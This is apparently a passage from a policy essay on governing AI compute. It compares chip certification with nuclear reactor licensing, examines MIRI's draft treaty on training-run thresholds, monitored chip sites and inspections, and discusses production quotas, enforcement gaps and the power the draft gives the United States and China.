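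### Why a chip is not like a reactor

The first difficulty with certifying AI chips is time. NuScale's safety review alone took three and a half years. A leading AI chip is useful for about two years, so even an 18-month review would use up most of that time if it began at release. Large designers plan their chips years ahead, so a review could start earlier, but NuScale's experience shows the risk of reviewing a design before it is finished.

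Reviewing only what has changed in a design would reduce the work. For a reactor that builds on an approved design, the NRC's caps imply about 47,700 staff hours, roughly half as many as for a new design. But Nvidia and its rivals release new AI chips about once a year, and a new production process or memory system can affect the whole chip.

A bigger problem, which the foundry rule shares, is that approving a chip doesn't control what people run on it. A reactor has one main use, and engineers can work out from its design how it might overheat or leak. The danger from AI chips depends on what people run on them and how many work together. A single H100 poses little danger, but a certificate for its design would be equally valid for someone who owned 100,000.

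Reviewing the software instead would be harder than reviewing a reactor. The NRC can compare a reactor with a numerical goal, such as less than one chance in 10,000 a year of serious core damage. Nobody can use the chips, data and planned amount of compute to calculate in a similar way what a model will be able to do. A developer can also change a model after a review, and a thief can copy it to another country.

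### What a regulator could still certify

A chip's security features are a better candidate for certification than the whole chip. They could include an unforgeable identity, a way to confirm the chip's location, and a circuit that blocks altered control software from running. Engineers can test these features against a written standard without knowing which models the chip will run. If designers put the features in a separate block, they could reuse it across several chip generations and seek a new review only when they changed the block or its connections to the rest of the chip.

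The United States and Canada already certify encryption products in a similar way. Accredited laboratories test the product at the maker's expense, and the two governments issue a certificate that normally lasts five years. That is a better model for chips than a 40-year reactor certificate. Reactor owners value a certificate because the regulator can't easily reopen it, but someone may find a way around a chip's security a week after approval, so a chip regulator would need the power to suspend a certificate at once.

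Fees would again be hardest on small designers. Suppose a security review takes 1,000 hours at $337 an hour, or $337,000. A company that sells a million chips would pay 34 cents a chip. The university team would pay more than $8,400 for each of its forty chips, using up most of its $400,000 grant. A waiver like the FDA's would solve this if the team formed a company. Otherwise, an exemption like the NRC's for educational institutions would probably solve it. The government could also pay once to certify a standard security block and let small designers use it for free.

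A regulator could certify monitoring equipment for data centres in much the same way. It would approve a standard set of power meters, network sensors and tamper-proof records, and inspectors would check that each site had installed them properly. As with a reactor, some questions would have to be settled separately for each site, such as who owns it, who can enter and which customers use its chips. The operator would need a new check if it doubled the number of chips or connected the site to another.

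For training runs, the regulator could pre-approve the developer's procedures, such as how it tests a model during training and who can stop the run. An approved developer could then start runs below a stated size without further approval, and the regulator would review larger ones individually. This would resemble a nuclear licence more than a certified design, because a review of one model would provide little evidence about the next. Drafters of an AI treaty who cite nuclear precedents face the same limit, because inspectors can count chips and read meters much more reliably than they can judge what a model will do.

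## A draft treaty that would put AI chips in monitored facilities

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, have drafted a treaty that would treat AI chips somewhat like nuclear material. States would declare their chips, inspectors would monitor them, and nobody could use them for a large training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with notes on the precedents for each. The researchers expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to wipe out humanity, so they want to halt progress towards it until it is safe, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and other countries would join, but no government has adopted it.

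The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another version of the treaty. That version uses a different name for the inspection agency and puts some articles in a different order, so its article numbers don't all match those in the full report.

### Which training runs need approval

Articles II and IV allow anyone to carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without approval, require advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and ban anything larger. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would have stopped training runs that developers were already doing. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because improving methods keep making it possible to train more capable models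 with the same amount of compute.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training a model gets after its first and usually largest run. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them were free to download. Governments can't take those models back, but they can try to stop people from improving them much. The notes describe the limit as a rule for these older models, but its wording also covers post-training of new ones.

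The university team's 200,000 chip-hours come to about 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed. The treaty would let the team use that much compute to train a model from scratch, with approval, but would ban using it to adapt an existing model.

A limit in FLOP can depend on the precision of the numbers, so Article II of the draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit numbers, whichever is higher. A developer therefore can't lower the count by switching formats.

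### Where the chips would go

Article V applies to any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, if the chips share a site, have fast connections to one another or work together on a job. This limit is far below that of the US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, which starts at 758 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

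Each state would have 120 days to find all its clusters above the limit and move them into sites it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspection agency. Private owners could keep ownership of their chips. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally stay where it is once it had cameras and other security equipment. The owner of a cluster with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to send the chips to a larger site and use them over the network, as cloud customers already do. The draft doesn't settle what happens to clusters between these sizes, such as Britain's Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 chips.

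States would update their lists of chips every 90 days. Nobody could move a chip without 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

People could keep running existing AI models at the declared sites. Under Article VII, inspectors would use cameras, power meters and network measurements to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. They could repeat some of the declared work to see whether it matched its description. They could also limit the speed of the links between chips, because training usually needs much faster links than running a finished model. If the agency couldn't be sure what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

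### Why the limit is sixteen

The chip limit follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that H100s reach half of their peak 8-bit speed, so 16 of them perform

16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

Dividing the thresholds by that speed gives

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years.

Somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore break the approval rule in just over a week, but would need two years of uninterrupted work to reach the size that the treaty bans. Larger clusters get there much faster:

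| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Very difficult | Year 2 |

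At the same rate, Meta's Prometheus site, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 22 minutes. Inspectors who visited only occasionally could easily miss a computation that short, which is why the draft calls for continuous monitoring.

The dates in the last column come from an appendix on finding chips. They conflict with Article V, which allows 120 days for clusters of every size. The longer timetable looks more realistic because small clusters are hard to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as five electric kettles.

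### Fabs, machines and new chip designs

Under Article VI, the same agency would oversee chip production, including high-bandwidth memory, processor dies, packaging and final assembly. Its inspectors would count and track the output, whereas the Pentagon's trusted plants exist to protect the designs. A fab the agency couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, though it could still make other kinds.

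The United States and China, which initially form the treaty's Executive Council, could also agree to cap the world's yearly output of AI chips. This would stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty. The draft doesn't divide such a cap among fabs or their customers, so TSMC would presumably still decide how to split its smaller output among its customers.

The draft treaty would normally allow chip sales between member countries but not to other countries. Every transfer of a chipmaking machine, however, would need the consent of the whole council. China could therefore veto the delivery of an ASML machine to TSMC, and the United States could veto one to SMIC.

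Taiwan is an especially awkward case. Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it does for its nuclear plants under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan would then have no vote, while China, which claims the island as its territory, would have a veto over Taiwan's most important industry.

Article VIII restricts research that could weaken the treaty, including the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. A data centre with efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, so it is easier to hide. The university team's whole project is a chip that runs language models on less electricity. At best, the agency would class it as "controlled" research and monitor it. If the agency banned it, no member country could fund, host, teach or publish the work.

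Stopping progress in chips would make a year's wait for an access decision less harmful to researchers, because chips would stay useful for longer than the present two years or so.

### A medical model at 10²³ FLOP

Suppose a group of Canadian hospitals wants to train a model from scratch to read medical scans, using 10²³ FLOP. The run would take about 28,000 hours on one H100, or a little over a day on 1,000 of them. Each H100 costs the owner of a large data centre an estimated 80 cents or slightly more an hour, so the machine time would come to about $23,000.

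Before the run starts, Canada, as the member state, must report it to the agency. Canada must supply all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the agency can ask for more documents. The agency's staff may examine the scans only under supervision, with a log of what they see. They also approve a set of small changes that the hospitals may make during training.

An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically at the site, must then approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on the agency's approved list, which developers can reuse once the agency has accepted them. If the hospitals had invented a better training method, they would first have to get it onto the list.

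The agency can monitor training and ask for copies of the model at any stage. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The United States or China could apparently cancel the pause, because each can veto the agency's decisions.

The clause most likely to spare the hospitals this procedure lets the agency make exceptions for medical technology. The agency could allow medical runs above 10²⁴ FLOP or presume that it will approve smaller ones. But the draft doesn't make clear whether that presumption would also bind the American and Chinese inspectors.

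The hospitals would probably rather adapt an existing model than train one from scratch. In that case their run would be exactly at the post-training limit, and they couldn't exceed it without an exception.

Another possible concern is who would get the finished model. Article XIII bars states from accessing models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. But Article X requires the agency to give the United States and China everything it receives, and Article IV lets it collect copies of the model. A final treaty would have to state which rule takes precedence. Sastry and colleagues warn that any regulator with so much information about AI development would be an unusually attractive target for spies.

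### Refusals, costs and machine time

A refused applicant would have very few rights. The American and Chinese inspectors would not have to answer by a deadline or give reasons. Article IV spells out only one ground for refusal, that the agency did not get enough access to the data, but the inspectors could refuse on other grounds.

The hospitals couldn't appeal, because Article XI deals with disputes between states. They would have to persuade Canada to complain. The government whose inspector had refused would then have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't satisfy Canada, Canada could turn to the council, but the inspector's government would have a veto there. Researchers can ask the agency to clarify or change the rules on restricted research, but the draft gives them no right to challenge a decision about a particular run.

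The council's members, at first the United States and China, would pay the agency's regular budget in shares they set themselves. The draft mentions no application or review fee, which would make approval cheaper for the hospitals than a nuclear licence. But without fee income, the agency would depend entirely on those two governments. If either cut its contribution, there might be too few inspectors, and applicants would wait longer because there is no deadline for a decision.

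The draft also doesn't specify who pays for security equipment at private sites, for moving small clusters, or for time lost when inspectors order chips switched off. These sums could be large. Switching off 1,000 H100s for 30 days wastes 720,000 chip-hours, worth about $600,000 at the same rate. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity at monitored sites, but don't require either. In the United States, the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation if it took the chips.

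The draft treaty doesn't give anyone a share of computing time. Chip owners could still choose their customers and set their prices, as long as the use was legal. A university without chips would be no better off than it is now, and one with 24 H100s would have to move them to a monitored facility owned by someone else. The facility's owner might charge rent, which the draft doesn't regulate.

### Reserves, quotas and a world computing authority

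Sastry and colleagues discuss a compute reserve, an idea that focuses more on who should get compute. Governments could use public computing power to support work that markets neglect, such as public health, or to develop defences against cyberattacks before more dangerous systems spread. The paper acknowledges that many economists would rather give people money than goods. But during a shortage, a cash grant doesn't move a small buyer up the queue at a foundry that doesn't sell to the highest bidder. A government that already held compute could give it to the buyer directly, but would still need to choose among applicants, as INCITE and Britain's AIRR do.

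*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting how many powerful chips companies may make. Countries would agree on production quotas and divide them among their manufacturers, who would need a licence to produce above a set level. Inspectors would compare factory records with shipments. The proposal borrows from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs according to expected legitimate need, and from OPEC, the oil producers' group.

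Both precedents show how hard this would be for chips. Hospitals' need for morphine changes slowly, but demand for AI chips is harder to forecast, and TSMC sends people to inspect building sites because it can't trust its customers' estimates. OPEC's members have often produced more than their quotas. A quota would also make the present chip shortage worse. Manufacturers would probably keep their largest buyers, so small customers wouldn't benefit unless the quota reserved a share for newcomers.

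A more ambitious design from 2026 would put most of the world's advanced computing power under a single international organisation, modelled partly on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s. The organisation would develop AI at a few monitored sites, and member countries would use the results for approved purposes. Each would get a quota of computing time that took account of its population and needs. A large enough minority of countries could switch off the chips, which would give them some power over the organisation.

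Only this design would settle how much machine time each country gets, which is also the main obstacle to adopting it. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but accounts for 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022, so it would lose most of its share under a quota based on population. Even a generous national quota wouldn't guarantee a particular university any machine time, because each government would still need rules for dividing its quota.

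### Too much power for two governments

The MIRI draft gives the United States and China great power over the other members, because the two can agree to amend the treaty without a vote by the rest. A country that dislikes an amendment can leave with 12 months' notice, but must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. South Korea, for example, would have to give up Samsung's leading-edge fabs.

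The United States and China could also each block inspections of their own sites. A country that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice inspection, but the whole council must agree to it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. The United States and China could still check on each other with spies and satellites, but most other countries have much less ability to do so.

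Scher and colleagues reply that the two countries lead in AI and that no agreement can work without them. They say a small council can act quickly and admit new members later. They also argue that the current race is the bigger threat to freedom, because one to ten people at a private company might control the first superintelligence.

That is a good argument for having a treaty if the drafters' fears are right, but not for every power in this one. The drafters set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP partly because they expect models below that size to be safe with current methods. An independent panel that heard appeals about smaller runs would therefore add little danger. It could order a new review if an inspector refused the hospitals' model for commercial or political reasons, while the ban on larger runs stayed in place. Giving other countries a vote on amendments would be harder, because it would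 slow decisions the drafters think may be urgent.

### Is sixteen chips too few?

Another objection is that 16 chips are too few to be dangerous. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about 1,000 years. With a limit of 64, many laboratories would not have to move their chips, and the same training run would still take about 250 years.

The draft sets its ban on training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer would need two years to reach that with 16 chips, the limit for a private cluster, but only six months with 64, and might finish before anyone noticed. The limit of 16 therefore makes sense if 10²⁴ FLOP is the right threshold. A government that accepted a higher threshold could allow larger private clusters. Scher and colleagues lean towards a stricter limit and say it might have to fall to eight chips.

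Sixteen unmonitored chips could finish the hospitals' run in 73 days, so the low limit alone would not prevent runs of that size. The approval rule for them depends mainly on people obeying the law.

### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Finding the chips is a harder problem. Satellites can spot the buildings, power lines and waste heat of a site with 10,000 chips. The drafters aren't sure that governments could find every site with 1,000 chips, and a site of that size could complete a banned run in under two weeks. They propose tracing chips through sales records, interviews with technicians and checks on the repair trade, and protecting whistleblowers. These methods should work reasonably well for chips that companies bought openly, less well for the hundreds of thousands smuggled into China, and worst if a government helped to hide the chips.

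A violator could also spread a training run over several small sites. Article V forbids this, but inspectors would have to notice that the sites were working together. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind in which developers trained a model across separate machines with about a hundredth of the usual connection speed and got similar results. Limits on connection speed, one of the draft's ways to tell training from ordinary use, may therefore become less effective.

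Better algorithms would weaken the limits even if inspectors found every chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after two years to keep the same level of safety. After three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit.

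This is why the draft restricts research as well as hardware. States would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is possible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them, and a few hundred people probably do the most important work.

That argument has become weaker since 2025. The drafters judged that existing models weren't good enough to advance AI research much by themselves, so the treaty could let people keep running them. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading developers' research. Under the draft, somebody could ask a legal model on legal chips to look for a better training method, and the inspectors watching for training runs would see nothing wrong. Under a treaty signed today, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask models to do, which is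 much more intrusive than counting chips.

### Waiting for political will

Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't want this treaty yet. MIRI argues that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss, and proposes a gradual route to the full agreement. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure such as power grids, and by tracking their own chips. They would later warn each other of large training runs, share some information about their data centres and test inspection methods together before negotiating binding limits.

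The early steps are useful even to people who reject a ban. A reliable register of large clusters would help enforce export controls, and joint tests would show whether inspectors can tell training from other work. But these steps would take years, during which developers would improve their algorithms and the number of chips to find would keep growing. If a crisis made governments act, they would probably start from whatever text was ready. Negotiators in a hurry could easily leave out applicants' rights and the division of costs, so drafters would do better to add them now.
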